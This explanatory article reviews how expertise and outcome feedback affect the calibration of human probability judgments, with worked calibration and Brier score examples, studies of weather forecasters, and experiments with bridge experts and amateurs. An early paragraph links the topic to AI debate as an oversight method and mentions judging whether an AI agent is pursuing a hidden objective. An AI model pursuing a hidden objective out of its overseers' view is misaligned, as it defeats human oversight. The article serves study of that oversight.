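# How expertise and outcome feedback affect the calibration of human probability judgments

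## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the things judged turn out to be true. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about seventy of them. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, name meteorologists and bridge players as very well calibrated. They contrast them with physicians, who may be overconfident, and the political experts studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who were overconfident. Years of practice alone do not explain the difference, since expertise improved the bridge players' forecasts but made no difference to those of Tetlock's experts.

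The puzzle matters for a method of supervising AI called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite answers to a question and a judge, often a human, decides which is right. Such methods can break a hard question into smaller claims for the human to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that these methods assume one person can judge each claim correctly, while some claims will stay hard enough for experts to disagree. Their example is how relevant a given experiment is to whether a new AI agent is pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can look up the answer, so the main reason to trust a judge who says 80% is how often that judge has been right elsewhere when saying 80%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge debates on scientific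 topics outside their expertise. Those who afterwards rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. The scale measured confidence and not strictly probability, but anyone who read the ratings as probabilities would have trusted those judgments too much.

### The basic terms

One judgment cannot show whether a person is calibrated. Someone who gives a 70% probability to a claim that turns out false may still be well calibrated, because about three in ten such claims should be false. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of probabilities*, contrast this with a clearly miscalibrated judge who gives 70% to 10,000 independent claims, only 25 of which are true.

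Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme than the observed frequencies, and underconfidence means stating less extreme ones. Someone who gives each of a set of claims an 80% probability is overconfident if 70% of them are true and underconfident if 95% are. Below 50% the direction flips, so someone who says 10% about claims that come true a quarter of the time is also overconfident, being too sure that the claims are false. Many experiments avoid this complication by having people pick an answer first and then say how likely it is to be right. A typical question, quoted by Juslin, Winman and Olsson, is whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. Overconfidence on a set of such questions is the average stated probability minus the proportion of right answers.

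The base rate of an event is the share of all cases in which it occurs. If it rains in a city on one day in five, the base rate of rain there is 20%, whatever the sky looks like today.

Outcome feedback means learning whether the thing judged turned out to be true. There is a theoretical reason to expect it to affect calibration. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that people whose beliefs obey the laws of probability should always expect to be calibrated if they know the outcomes of all earlier events each time they make a judgment. Without that feedback, they should expect to be calibrated on a set of events they regard as interchangeable only if they also view the events as independent.

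For example, suppose a hundred subclaims are all true if one assumption is true and all false otherwise, and the judge thinks the assumption is 70% likely. It is reasonable to give every subclaim a probability of 70%, but the judge knows in advance that the record will show either 100% or 0% of them to be true. If the judge had learned whether the first subclaim was true before judging the second, the judge would have changed the other ninety-nine probabilities. The theorem describes what a consistent reasoner should expect, and experiments are needed to find out whether real people learn from the outcomes they see.

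### Reading a calibration curve

A person's calibration is usually shown as a curve. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) describe how to draw one in *Calibration of Probabilities*, the first version of their review. A researcher collects many judgments on questions whose answers are known or soon will be, then groups them by stated probability, for example everything from 60% to 69%. The researcher plots the share of each group that was true (vertical axis) against the group's average stated probability (horizontal axis).

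If judgments are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. On questions where people choose an answer first, stated probabilities run from 50% to 100%, and a curve below the diagonal shows overconfidence. Where people can use the whole scale from 0% to 100%, an overconfident curve is flatter than the diagonal. It lies above the diagonal on the left, because events judged unlikely happen more often than predicted, and below it on the right. An underconfident curve is steeper than the diagonal and tends towards an S shape.

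When a curve runs below the diagonal along its whole length, the person overestimates the chance of "yes" at every level, as some early rain forecasters did. This is a different fault from being too sure in both directions.

The number of judgments behind each point on a calibration curve matters as much as where the point lies. A point at 90% that falls far from the diagonal may be based on only four answers, so its position could be due to chance.

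### The calibration index

To reduce the curve to one number, researchers average the squared gaps between stated probability and observed frequency, and weight each gap by how often the person used that probability. Mandel and Barnes give the formula for this calibration index:

CI = (1/N) Σ N_k (f_k − o_k)²

N is the total number of judgments, and k indexes the different probabilities the person used. For each k, f_k is the probability, N_k is the number of judgments made at that probability, and o_k is the share of claims given that probability that were true. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

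Take a judge who rules on a hundred claims, giving half of them 0.9 and half 0.3:

| Stated probability | Claims | True | Observed frequency | Gap | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The index is (50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0) / 100 = 0.005. Its square root, about 0.07, is on the probability scale and represents a typical gap of about 7 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes interpret the square root this way and call it the mean absolute deviation, but it is strictly a root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight. The plain average gap in the example is 5 points.

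Because the index squares the gaps, it doesn't show whether a judge is overconfident or underconfident. A judge whose 0.9 claims were all true would also score 0.005. Finding the direction of the error requires the curve or a signed measure such as the one Juslin and colleagues describe.

Small samples are a worse problem, because even an ideal judge will show some error on a short test, and a poor judge can get lucky. If a judge gives five claims a 70% probability, for example, the share that turn out to be true cannot be exactly 70%. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% where 35% would be right, and 80% where 70% would be right. On a test of 100 questions, the chance that this person looked perfectly calibrated could be as high as one half. Showing that an individual is well calibrated therefore requires a long record of judgments. Many studies pool the answers of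 a whole group to get enough data, which hides the differences between its members.

### Why calibration is not enough

A judge who knows the base rate and states it every time is well calibrated, but the answers don't help anyone tell true claims from false ones. In the example above, 55 of the 100 claims are true, so a judge who answered 0.55 to everything would have a calibration index of zero, better than the judge in the table. This second judge lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not.

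A common overall measure, the Brier score, takes both into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so that lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into parts:

Brier score = VI − DI + CI

VI depends only on the base rate and measures how uncertain the set of questions was. DI, the discrimination index, measures how far the observed frequencies at each stated probability spread around the base rate. For the judge in the table, VI is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The frequencies 0.8 and 0.3 each lie 0.25 from the base rate, so DI is 0.0625. The score is 0.2475 − 0.0625 + 0.005 = 0.19. The judge who always says 0.55 has a DI of zero and scores 0.2475, which is worse despite perfect calibration.

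Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that trainees can improve their calibration score by answering with the base rate, so they suggested showing trainees both parts of the score after each session.

### What the first reviews found

The contrast between expert groups goes back to the 1976 review, which found weather forecasters quite well calibrated and people in general poorly calibrated, mostly through overconfidence. In one large set of US Weather Bureau rain forecasts, the average error was only 3 percentage points. Armed forces personnel studying at the US Defense Intelligence School, British undergraduates and the staff of an American research institute all answered general-knowledge questions, and their calibration curves were similar, all well below the diagonal.

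*The Psychology of Confidence*, a report by the research firm Perceptronics on the project that produced the 1982 update, gives typical figures. People average 80% confidence but get 65% of the answers right. When they say they are 100% sure, they are right about 80% of the time. As their confidence rises from 50% to 100%, their accuracy may rise only from 50% to 80%.

Overconfidence tends to be greater on hard questions and to shrink or reverse on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found it across 16 of their own experiments and sub-experiments, in which the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92% but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People therefore adjust their confidence to difficulty, but not nearly enough. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked very hard questions, such as whether European or Asian children had drawn certain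 sketches or whether a stock would rise or fall over three weeks, accuracy was close to chance and was no higher when people were more confident.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether knowing a subject helps people see the limits of that knowledge by giving psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students answered 76% of each set correctly, so the two sets were equally difficult for them, and their calibration was the same on both. Graduate students in a small field are a modest test of expertise, but the wider set of studies reviewed in the update led to a similar conclusion. Knowing a subject did not guarantee good probability judgments unless people also had some training in judgment itself.

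Knowing about overconfidence only partly improves calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also gave 500 general-knowledge questions to eight academics who studied probability judgments. These experts had lowered their confidence so much that they were underconfident, and their confidence still varied too little between hard and easy questions.

The 1976 review offers some reasons why ordinary experience might teach so little. One is that people do not naturally group events by the probability they gave them, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman observed. Without that grouping, people would not notice if half of their 90% predictions failed. People also misremember their predictions, which makes the problem worse. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to judge possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and Russia, such as whether Nixon would meet Mao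 at least once. The students later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events that happened, and lower ones to events that did not.

The 1,921 original judgments in that study lay surprisingly close to the diagonal, even though the students had no special training and were not experts on foreign affairs. The reviewers had no explanation for the result. This exception shows that good calibration on one set of questions does not by itself prove skill.

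Researchers still disagree about how much overconfidence reflects their choice of questions. Koriat (2018) examines the claim that it comes merely from unrepresentative sampling. Raising the stakes or clarifying the instructions did not remove overconfidence. Training reduced it, but "only to a limited extent", according to the update's summary.

The update also warns that researchers have made substantial errors by comparing groups that differed in how much they knew about the questions. This warning applies to comparisons between weather forecasters and everyone else, because if one group answers easier questions, the hard-easy effect will make its members look less overconfident even if they are no better at judging probabilities.

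## Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated experts, and few other jobs give people as much practice at stating probabilities. A US forecaster on public duty gives the chance of precipitation as a number, such as 30%, for a particular area and period. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, studied a St. Louis office where forecasters covered three twelve-hour periods on each shift, such as today, tonight and tomorrow. Precipitation meant at least 0.01 inches in a rain gauge, so the outcome of every forecast was clear within about 36 hours. A forecaster working a hundred such shifts in a year would make three hundred forecasts and learn the outcome of each.

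Forecasters used to rely on words such as "chance" and "likely". In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, an account of an early trial of numerical forecasts in Philadelphia, Stallard noted that some forecasters used "chance" for a 50% probability and others for less than 20%. Because the word had no agreed meaning, nobody could check the calibration of forecasts that used it. The Travelers Weather Service, a private company, began publishing numerical probabilities in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. The National Weather Service tried them in Los Angeles and San Francisco soon afterwards and adopted them nationwide in 1965.

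### The professional record

Later work supported the 1976 review's favourable conclusion about rain forecasts. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from both routine forecasts and experiments that forecasters could give reliable probabilities (meteorologists use "reliable" to mean calibrated).

Meteorologists also calculate a skill score, which takes discrimination into account. This is the percentage by which a set of forecasts improves on the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate. In the notation used earlier,

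Skill = (DI − CI) / VI

A forecaster who always states the base rate has a skill score of zero, and the judge in the earlier worked example would score about 23%. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) reports a score of about 31% for Murphy and Winkler's sample of National Weather Service forecasts, so these forecasters were doing more than repeating the base rate.

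In the St. Louis study, fourteen forecasters made 771 sets of forecasts for the metropolitan area between November 1972 and March 1973, and Winkler and Murphy checked them against twenty rain gauges. The forecasters' usual task was to give the average chance of rain across the points in the area. Their forecasts averaged about 23%, and the average gauge recorded rain in 22.7% of the periods. Matching averages don't prove calibration, but the calibration curve was also fairly close to the diagonal. Where it departed from the diagonal, the forecasters were slightly underconfident, with low probabilities a little too high and high ones a little too low.

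The same forecasters did much worse on a question that was not part of their normal work, the chance of rain somewhere in the area, meaning at one or more of the twenty gauges. Their average probability was 24.0%, but it rained there in 33.2% of the periods. In 59 of the 771 sets, they gave the area a lower probability than one of its gauges, which is illogical because rain at any gauge counts as rain in the area. In another 689, they gave the area the same probability as their highest for a single gauge, which is correct only if rain anywhere in the area always reaches that gauge too.

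This comparison is unusually clean because the forecasters, the days and the weather were the same and only the question changed. Practice at forecasting rain at a point had not made the forecasters calibrated about rain across an area. Some of the error may have come from confusion over definitions, even though the response sheets defined each quantity. When Murphy and Winkler surveyed almost 700 National Weather Service forecasters, only 40.1% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, and 35.6% preferred to define it as the chance of rain anywhere in the area.

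The form of the question may also matter. In *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) asked four experienced forecasters in Denver to forecast high and low temperatures. All four started with a median, the temperature they thought the actual one was equally likely to exceed or fall below. Two of them then divided the possibilities on each side in the same way, to find a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the actual temperature and a wider range with a 75% chance. The other two used ranges of fixed width, 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit, and stated how likely each was to contain the actual temperature.

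| What the forecasters judged | Average stated probability | How often it happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain at an average point in the St. Louis area | 23% | 23% |
| Rain anywhere in the St. Louis area | 24% | 33% |
| Denver temperature within the "50%" range | 50% | 45% |
| Denver temperature within the "75%" range | 75% | 73% |
| Denver temperature within a 5-degree range | 60% | 46% |
| Denver temperature within a 9-degree range | 80% | 66% |

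The forecasters who chose their own ranges were close to calibrated, while those who used fixed widths were overconfident by 14 percentage points for both widths. Only two people used each method, so the difference may be due to the individuals rather than the method. Murphy and Winkler noted that even the fixed-width forecasts showed less overconfidence than many experiments on other topics had found, and they attributed this to the forecasters' knowledge of meteorology. Most participants in the other experiments were not experts on what they were judging.

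### Later audits of published forecasts

Bickel and Kim checked 169,163 rain forecasts from the website of The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster. The forecasts covered 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006, from the same day to nine days ahead. Up to about three days ahead, calibration was fairly good, and it was best for probabilities from 40% to 90%. Low probabilities were less trustworthy. For example, when the same-day forecast was 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The website gave that forecast 4,930 times, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.5 percentage points between the forecast and how often it rained.

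Calibration was much worse for forecasts a week or more ahead. Rain is harder to predict at that range, but a forecaster who knows little can stay calibrated by staying close to the base rate. Nine days ahead, the observed frequency of rain varied only from 12% to 32% across all the stated probabilities. Calibrated forecasts would have stayed within that range, but 0% and 60% were both common. The website also avoided forecasts of 50%, giving only 95 of them eight days ahead, compared with 4,082 forecasts of 60%. Skill fell from 36% on the same day to almost zero at seven days and −12% at eight, which means that always stating the base rate would have scored better than the eight-day forecasts.

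These long-range numbers came mostly from computers, because The Weather Channel's meteorologists rarely changed forecasts more than six days ahead. At shorter range, a meteorologist would change the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software would then adjust the underlying figures to fit, so the published number was still only partly a human judgment. The software counted any rain probability up to 29% as a dry forecast and seemed to treat them all as nearly equivalent. Bickel and Kim thought this might explain the errors at low probabilities. If so, the forecasters may have judged those days better than the published numbers indicate.

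A larger audit by Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, used 12.8 million forecasts to compare The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service and a private company, CustomWeather. The forecasts covered 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The National Weather Service underestimated the chance of rain on average. From April to September, its three-day-ahead forecasts averaged 15.8%, but it rained in 21.9% of the periods. Most of its probabilities in those months failed a statistical test of calibration.

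Even small errors can cause forecasts to fail the test, because there are about 250,000 forecasts for each season and lead time. For 10,000 forecasts of 30%, the observed frequency must be within about 1.2 points of 30% to pass. The test also treats the forecasts as independent, although one storm can bring rain to many stations. The Weather Service's website did not display probabilities of 0% and rarely displayed 10%, so the researchers counted a missing number as 0%. Any hidden 10% forecasts would have made the average forecast look lower than it was.

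The same forecasts had considerable skill. From October to March, the National Weather Service had a skill score of 47% one day ahead and 33% three days ahead. From April to September, its scores were 36% and 22%. Nearly all of this skill came from discrimination, which contributed about ten times as much to the score as imperfect calibration subtracted. The National Weather Service's forecasts were more skilful than The Weather Channel's in almost every region and season.

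### Students in a forecasting game

Meteorology students at Rutgers University were not well calibrated. *Experiences with a Probabilistic Forecasting Game for Meteorology Students* (Decker) analysed 6,688 rain forecasts that students made for a class game between spring 2010 and autumn 2011. When they gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained 47% of the time. It rained 5% of the time when they said 0%, and 94% of the time when they said 100%.

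The overall figures combine opposite errors at the game's two locations. For New Brunswick, where the students had their classes, rain followed only 12% of forecasts that gave it a 50% chance. Decker thought this was partly because the game did not count traces of rain and students failed to allow for that. For the other location, which the instructor chose for its difficulty, the students' probabilities were generally too low.

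The students did get feedback, because the game scored every forecast with a version of the Brier score, which penalized confident mistakes more than cautious ones. But they forecast only once or twice a week, and during the term they had no charts comparing their stated probabilities with what happened. Their results suggest that knowing the outcomes is not enough to produce good calibration, at least with so little practice. It is unclear from them how much feedback accounts for the professionals' better record, because the students also had less experience and had to forecast for a location chosen to be difficult. Decker planned to give future students such charts but did not expect to run a perfectly controlled experiment.

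### Tests of feedback over time

An experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands came closer to a direct test. Allan Murphy and Harald Daan compared probability forecasts from the first year, before the forecasters saw their own results, with forecasts from the second year, after they had seen them. Murphy (1985) summarised the comparison in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*. By the second year the forecasters had both feedback and a year's practice at stating probabilities, so an improvement could have come from either. To separate the two, the experiment would have needed a second group who practised for the same year without seeing their results.

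Researchers tracked the calibration of 6,159 precipitation forecasts over time at the National Weather Service's office in Pittsburgh. These forecasts were more demanding than a single chance of rain. According to *Krzysztofowicz approach*, a guide from the Weather Service's parent agency, NOAA, the forecaster gives the probability of precipitation and then two amounts. If precipitation occurs, it should have a 50% chance of exceeding the smaller amount and a 25% chance of exceeding the larger. If a forecaster is calibrated, precipitation will exceed the larger amount on about a quarter of the wet occasions.

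A long record like this can show whether calibration changes, but not why. Forecasters gain experience while they receive feedback, and over the same years their colleagues may change and their computer models may improve. So neither the Zierikzee nor the Pittsburgh design can show that feedback alone makes forecasters calibrated.

### Other explanations for good calibration

Forecasters may be well calibrated partly because they have statistical guidance, which is a probability that a computer calculates from weather models and past data. The system in use in the early 1970s took the output of a physical model of the atmosphere, such as a predicted humidity of 80%, and looked up how often rain had followed similar output in the past. If forecasters simply copied the result, their good calibration would come from the computer's calculation rather than their own judgment.

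Murphy and Winkler studied nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle from December 1972 to March 1973. The forecasters gave a probability of rain after looking at all their information except the computer's forecast. They then saw the computer's probability and gave a final one. When their first probability differed from the computer's, they moved on average only about a fifth of the way towards the computer's. For example, a forecaster who first said 30% and then saw a computer forecast of 50% would typically have ended up at about 34%. The forecasters' scores were virtually the same before and after they saw the computer's forecast. The computer scored slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and worse in Seattle.

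The forecasters were clearly not copying the guidance, but the experiment probably understated its influence because they saw it only after forming an opinion. Mountains and other local features strongly affected precipitation in both regions, and the guidance did not yet account for them well, so the forecasters had good reason to discount it. Earlier experience with the guidance might also have taught them how often rain follows certain conditions. Comparing forecasts made minutes before and after they saw one day's guidance cannot detect that kind of learning.

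Known base rates could also help by giving forecasters a starting point, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the professionals' forecasts had considerable skill. The St. Louis forecasters' average forecast was 23%, close to the 22.7% frequency of rain across the twenty gauges during the experiment. The historical average was lower, with rain at the official gauge in 18.4% of periods over the same months in 1950–1964.

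Base rates make it harder to interpret the errors about rain anywhere in the area. The forecasters had records for the official gauge, but little reason to know how often rain fell on at least one of twenty gauges. They probably had little feedback on that question either. Feedback, known base rates, or both could therefore explain the contrast between the familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Forecasters' predictions also do not affect whether it rains, and the gauge records the result whatever the forecast was. Forecasters therefore avoid selective feedback, in which people's own judgments determine which outcomes they learn. Because this is true of all rain forecasts, researchers can measure how much it helps only by comparing forecasters with other professions.

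Good feedback may not stop forecasters from erring in one direction when they have a motive to. Joslyn (2007) cites evidence that forecasters overstate the chance of dangerous weather when safety is at stake, although experienced forecasters generally give reliable probabilities. Missing a storm can do far more harm than a false alarm, so a forecaster who knows how often storms occur may still give too high a probability.

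### The human role in modern forecasts

Computers have taken over much of the work of calculating weather probabilities. By 1984, when the review *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* was published, the National Weather Service was using statistical methods to calculate probabilities for many kinds of weather. Murphy compared human and computer forecasts and found that the computer forecasts had improved at least as much as the human ones. Murphy called for controlled experiments on how forecasters combine information from different sources, including the computer.

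Since 1997, a US government modelling centre has produced daily rain probabilities without human judgment. Zhu and Toth (2002) explain in *Calibration of PQPF Forecasts Based on the NCEP Global Ensemble* that the centre runs a set of related forecasts, called an ensemble, and counts how many predict a given amount of rain. If 30 out of 100 do, the probability is 30%. The raw probabilities are not always well calibrated, because the weather model and the method of creating the ensemble are imperfect. Zhu and Toth therefore tested an algorithm to correct the bias in these probabilities.

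Bickel and Kim concluded that meteorologists at The Weather Channel added considerable skill in the mid-2000s, because the forecasts they edited were much better calibrated than those for seven to nine days ahead, which were unedited. Part of the gap in skill reflects the difficulty of predicting further ahead, but forecasts should vary less as prediction gets harder. In the 2008–2010 data, The Weather Channel's warm-season forecasts varied more for eight days ahead than for the next day. CustomWeather's forecasts showed a similar jump at seven days, so a change in the computer methods used at that range might also have contributed.

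Modern rain probabilities can combine human judgment, several computer models and automatic corrections, so their calibration is weak evidence about human judgment. The St. Louis and Denver experiments are small and old, but they are better evidence because the forecasters chose the probabilities themselves.

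## Bridge players

Bridge players are a useful comparison with weather forecasters because they make their judgments without a computer's help. A player relies on thirteen cards and the other players' bids, and finds out within minutes whether a judgment was right. Unlike forecasters, players influence the outcome, and the two partnerships want opposite results.

Four people play bridge in two partnerships. Each deal consists of thirteen rounds called tricks, in which every player puts down one card and the best card wins. Before play starts, the partnerships hold an auction in which they bid by promising to win a number of tricks. The highest bid becomes the contract, which is a bet that the partnership will win at least that many. One member of that partnership, the declarer, plays both partners' cards, while the other, the dummy, sits out the play. Their opponents, the defenders, try to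 make the contract fail.

Opponents who expect a contract to fail can double it, which increases both the penalty for failure and the reward for success. For one common contract, worth 420 points, a double adds 170 points to the reward but only 50 to the penalty for falling one trick short. Opponents who expect to beat it by a single trick therefore need to be at least 77% sure before doubling.

The scoring gives players a reason to think about probabilities on every deal. But according to *Calibration and incentives* (Krawczyk and Wilamowski, 2022), they seldom make explicit forecasts and never say them aloud before the end of play. They have therefore had less practice at putting numbers on probabilities than weather forecasters, who publish a number every day.

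### Keren's experts and amateurs

Keren (1987), in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, asked Dutch players after each auction to estimate the probability that the contract would succeed. Sixteen experts gave 448 estimates and 28 amateurs gave 672. Both groups played the same deals.

| | Experts | Amateurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimate minus share of contracts that succeeded | −4.6 points | +10.7 points |
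| Estimates that claimed certainty | 2.5% | 29% |
| How often those estimates were right | 100% | 78% |
| Doubled contracts that succeeded anyway | 1 of 26 | 8 of 17 |

The experts were well calibrated, though they expected slightly too few contracts to succeed. The amateurs expected too many to succeed. They claimed certainty more than ten times as often as the experts, and were wrong more than a fifth of the time when they did. People answering general-knowledge questions are wrong about as often when they claim to be certain, so on this measure the amateurs seem to have learned very little from playing bridge as a hobby.

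The experts' perfect record when certain rests on only about eleven estimates (2.5% of 448). If experts were right 78% of the time when certain, like the amateurs, they would still have about a one in fifteen chance of getting all eleven right. Their reluctance to claim certainty is stronger evidence that they judged differently from the amateurs.

The amateurs' estimates also favoured their own side, with declarers and their partners more optimistic about the contract than defenders were. The experts' estimates showed no such bias. Wishful thinking could explain the amateurs' bias, but so could the fact that players see their own strong cards and not their opponents'. An amateur who gives too little thought to the hidden cards will favour their own side even without wishful thinking.

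A double is a judgment about probability that requires no number. When opponents doubled an expert's contract, it nearly always failed, whereas amateurs' doubled contracts succeeded almost half the time. If the cases were independent, luck alone would produce a gap this large in the experts' favour only about once in 900 tries.

Better judgment may explain only part of the gap. Players sometimes bid a contract they expect to fail, because they will lose fewer points from the penalty than from letting the opponents play their own contract. If experts did this more often, some of the doubles at their tables would have been easy decisions. Expert defenders are also better at defeating doubled contracts.

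Playing skill similarly complicates the comparison between experts and amateurs. Experts judged contracts that other experts had bid and were about to play, and strong players probably make fewer unpredictable mistakes. The amateurs may therefore have had a harder forecasting task even with identical cards, and the hard-easy effect would make them look more overconfident. A calibrated amateur would allow for such mistakes, but comparing judgment alone would require both groups to forecast the same contracts played by the same people.

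The study also had fewer independent observations than the number of estimates suggests. Four players at a table judge the same contract, so if all of them answered each time, the experts' 448 estimates covered only 112 contracts and the amateurs' 672 covered 168. The same deals also came up at several tables. One deal with an unlucky arrangement of cards could therefore make many estimates less accurate, and the usual statistical tests would understate how much the results depend on chance.

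### Related items and two processes

Keren thought the nature of the game helped explain the experts' calibration. Earlier studies had mostly used general-knowledge questions, which have little to do with each other. Learning whether Finland has more people than Zambia doesn't help anyone decide which of two rivers is longer. Keren called bridge deals "related items" because they involve judgments similar enough that players can learn something about the next from the outcome of one.

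For example, when the defenders hold five cards of a suit between them, the cards split 3-2 about 68% of the time. Hardly any two deals are identical, but this situation comes up constantly, and a player who always counts on a 3-2 split will be wrong about one time in three. Daily rain forecasts for one city are related to one another in much the same way, because similar weather patterns recur.

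Related items give people a chance to learn, but according to Keren, good calibration also depends on two mental processes. The first is building a model of the situation, which in bridge means working out where the hidden cards probably are and what has to happen for the contract to succeed. The second is turning the resulting feeling of certainty into a number. People can make mistakes in either process, so experience has to improve both.

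Suppose a contract will succeed only if the five missing cards in a suit split 3-2 and a particular opponent holds a particular king. The first condition has a 68% chance and the second about 50%, so the contract has roughly a 34% chance of succeeding. A player who overlooks the king will be too confident, however well they handle numbers. Another player may notice both conditions and feel suitably doubtful, but still put the chance of success at 60%.

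Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had already separated the feeling of confidence from its translation into a number, and they suspected that the translation was the main problem. People are right more often when they feel surer, so their feelings must carry some information about their accuracy. If the error is only in the translation, training might correct it.

The record of doubled contracts suggests that the amateurs had more than trouble expressing their beliefs as numbers, because they judged badly even when nobody asked for a number. This evidence isn't conclusive, since deciding how much doubt justifies a double resembles choosing a number. But other research also points to differences in how experts understand a deal. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, cites evidence that expert bridge players plan further ahead than weaker ones.

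General knowledge of probability seems to be a poor substitute for this kind of understanding. Bolger also describes a study by Keren and Willem Wagenaar in which professional statisticians did no better than lay people at estimating how likely particular card combinations were in blackjack.

An experiment with students gives more direct evidence that knowledge of a subject doesn't always go with good calibration. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, showed 84 undergraduates slides of artworks and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. One group then saw graphs of their own calibration and received advice on improving it. A second group heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third received no training. All three groups then judged new slides.

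Among the students who saw their calibration graphs, overconfidence on hard slides fell from 18.8 to 10.6 percentage points, but discrimination did not improve. On easy slides they went from slight overconfidence to slight underconfidence, so they may simply have learned to give less extreme answers.

The lecture had almost the opposite effect. On hard slides, the share of correct answers rose from 57% to 71% and discrimination improved, but overconfidence stayed at about 18 points. On easy slides, overconfidence rose from 4 to 11 points because the students' confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

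These two kinds of training do not match Keren's two processes exactly, and an afternoon's lecture is very different from years of bridge. Still, the results are what we would expect if building a better model and choosing a suitable number were separate skills, in which case a bridge player could learn a great deal about the game and remain overconfident.

### Amateurs in Warsaw

Krawczyk and Wilamowski repeated Keren's procedure in 2019 with a much larger group, 190 players at four amateur tournaments in Warsaw. After each auction, the players privately wrote the probability that the contract would succeed on a card and folded it. They made 2,318 predictions in all. Each tournament had 27 deals, and players made predictions on an average of about twelve.

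The players were poorly calibrated at both ends of the scale. Only about 75% of the contracts they considered certain or almost certain succeeded, close to the 78% for Keren's amateurs. About 40% of the contracts they considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded. Their average prediction was 68.8%, and Krawczyk and Wilamowski's regression estimates imply that this was about 8 percentage points too high. Keren's amateurs overestimated by a similar amount.

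Some of the error at the extremes may come from carelessness. Stone and Opel note that random error in people's answers flattens a calibration curve, which can make them appear overconfident even if they have no consistent tendency to be too sure. The Warsaw players filled in their cards during a tournament, so some of their numbers were probably hasty. Whatever the cause, the predictions would have misled anyone relying on them, because contracts that players called nearly impossible succeeded about four times in ten.

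Krawczyk and Wilamowski expected the declarers in Warsaw to give the contract a higher probability of success than the defenders did, and they planned to use the dummies to find out why. A dummy wants the contract to succeed but cannot affect the play. If the dummies' probabilities were as high as the declarers', the cause would be wishful thinking. If they were no higher than the defenders', the cause would be the declarers' overconfidence in their own play.

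Players in all three roles gave similar predictions on average. Krawczyk and Wilamowski suggest that declarers may lower their estimates to avoid the disappointment of losing a contract they had called very likely, and that defenders may do something similar. The tendency to favour one's own side in Keren's study may not be typical of amateurs. The Warsaw players were badly calibrated without this bias, so it cannot be the main cause of their errors.

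The experiment also tested whether paying players for accuracy would improve their predictions. At two tournaments, three players chosen at random received 100 zlotys each, about 23 euros, regardless of their predictions. At the other two, three randomly chosen players received up to 200 zlotys depending on their Brier scores. The average distance between prediction and outcome was 1.6 points larger when players were paid for accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

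This was a fairly weak test of motivation. Each player at the paid tournaments had only about an 8% chance of winning anything, and the organisers did not explain the scoring in detail. All players at a tournament had the same payment scheme, so differences between the tournaments' deals could have hidden a small effect. Krawczyk and Wilamowski add that the players may already have been trying hard. But the result agrees with the earlier finding that higher stakes do not remove overconfidence.

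### Why feedback did not calibrate the amateurs

Amateurs learn the result of every contract as quickly and clearly as experts do, yet both the Dutch and the Warsaw amateurs were poorly calibrated. Prompt, unambiguous feedback is therefore not enough to produce good calibration. The results from Decker's meteorology students support the same conclusion, but those students forecast only once or twice a week, whereas a bridge player can see more than twenty results in a session.

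One possible reason is that a failed contract does not show that a player's private estimate was wrong, since the cards may have been unlucky or the declarer may have made a mistake. Players would see a pattern only if they grouped their estimates by probability. People do not naturally do this, as the 1976 review noted, and nobody gives bridge players a calibration curve that would do it for them.

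Even feedback on predictions may not correct overconfidence. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons (2013) followed competitive players at a local club for two months. The players predicted their results before each session and received accurate feedback on their predictions afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with the other players and remembered past results without bias, but they remained overconfident, especially the weaker players.

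Simons thought this might reflect irrational optimism, in which people expect to do better this time than they usually do. The players predicted their scores for a whole session, not the chance that one contract would succeed, so the study does not measure calibration in the sense used here. Hope may also influence predictions about oneself more than other predictions. Even so, the players' feedback did not correct their predictions, although it was the kind that should have.

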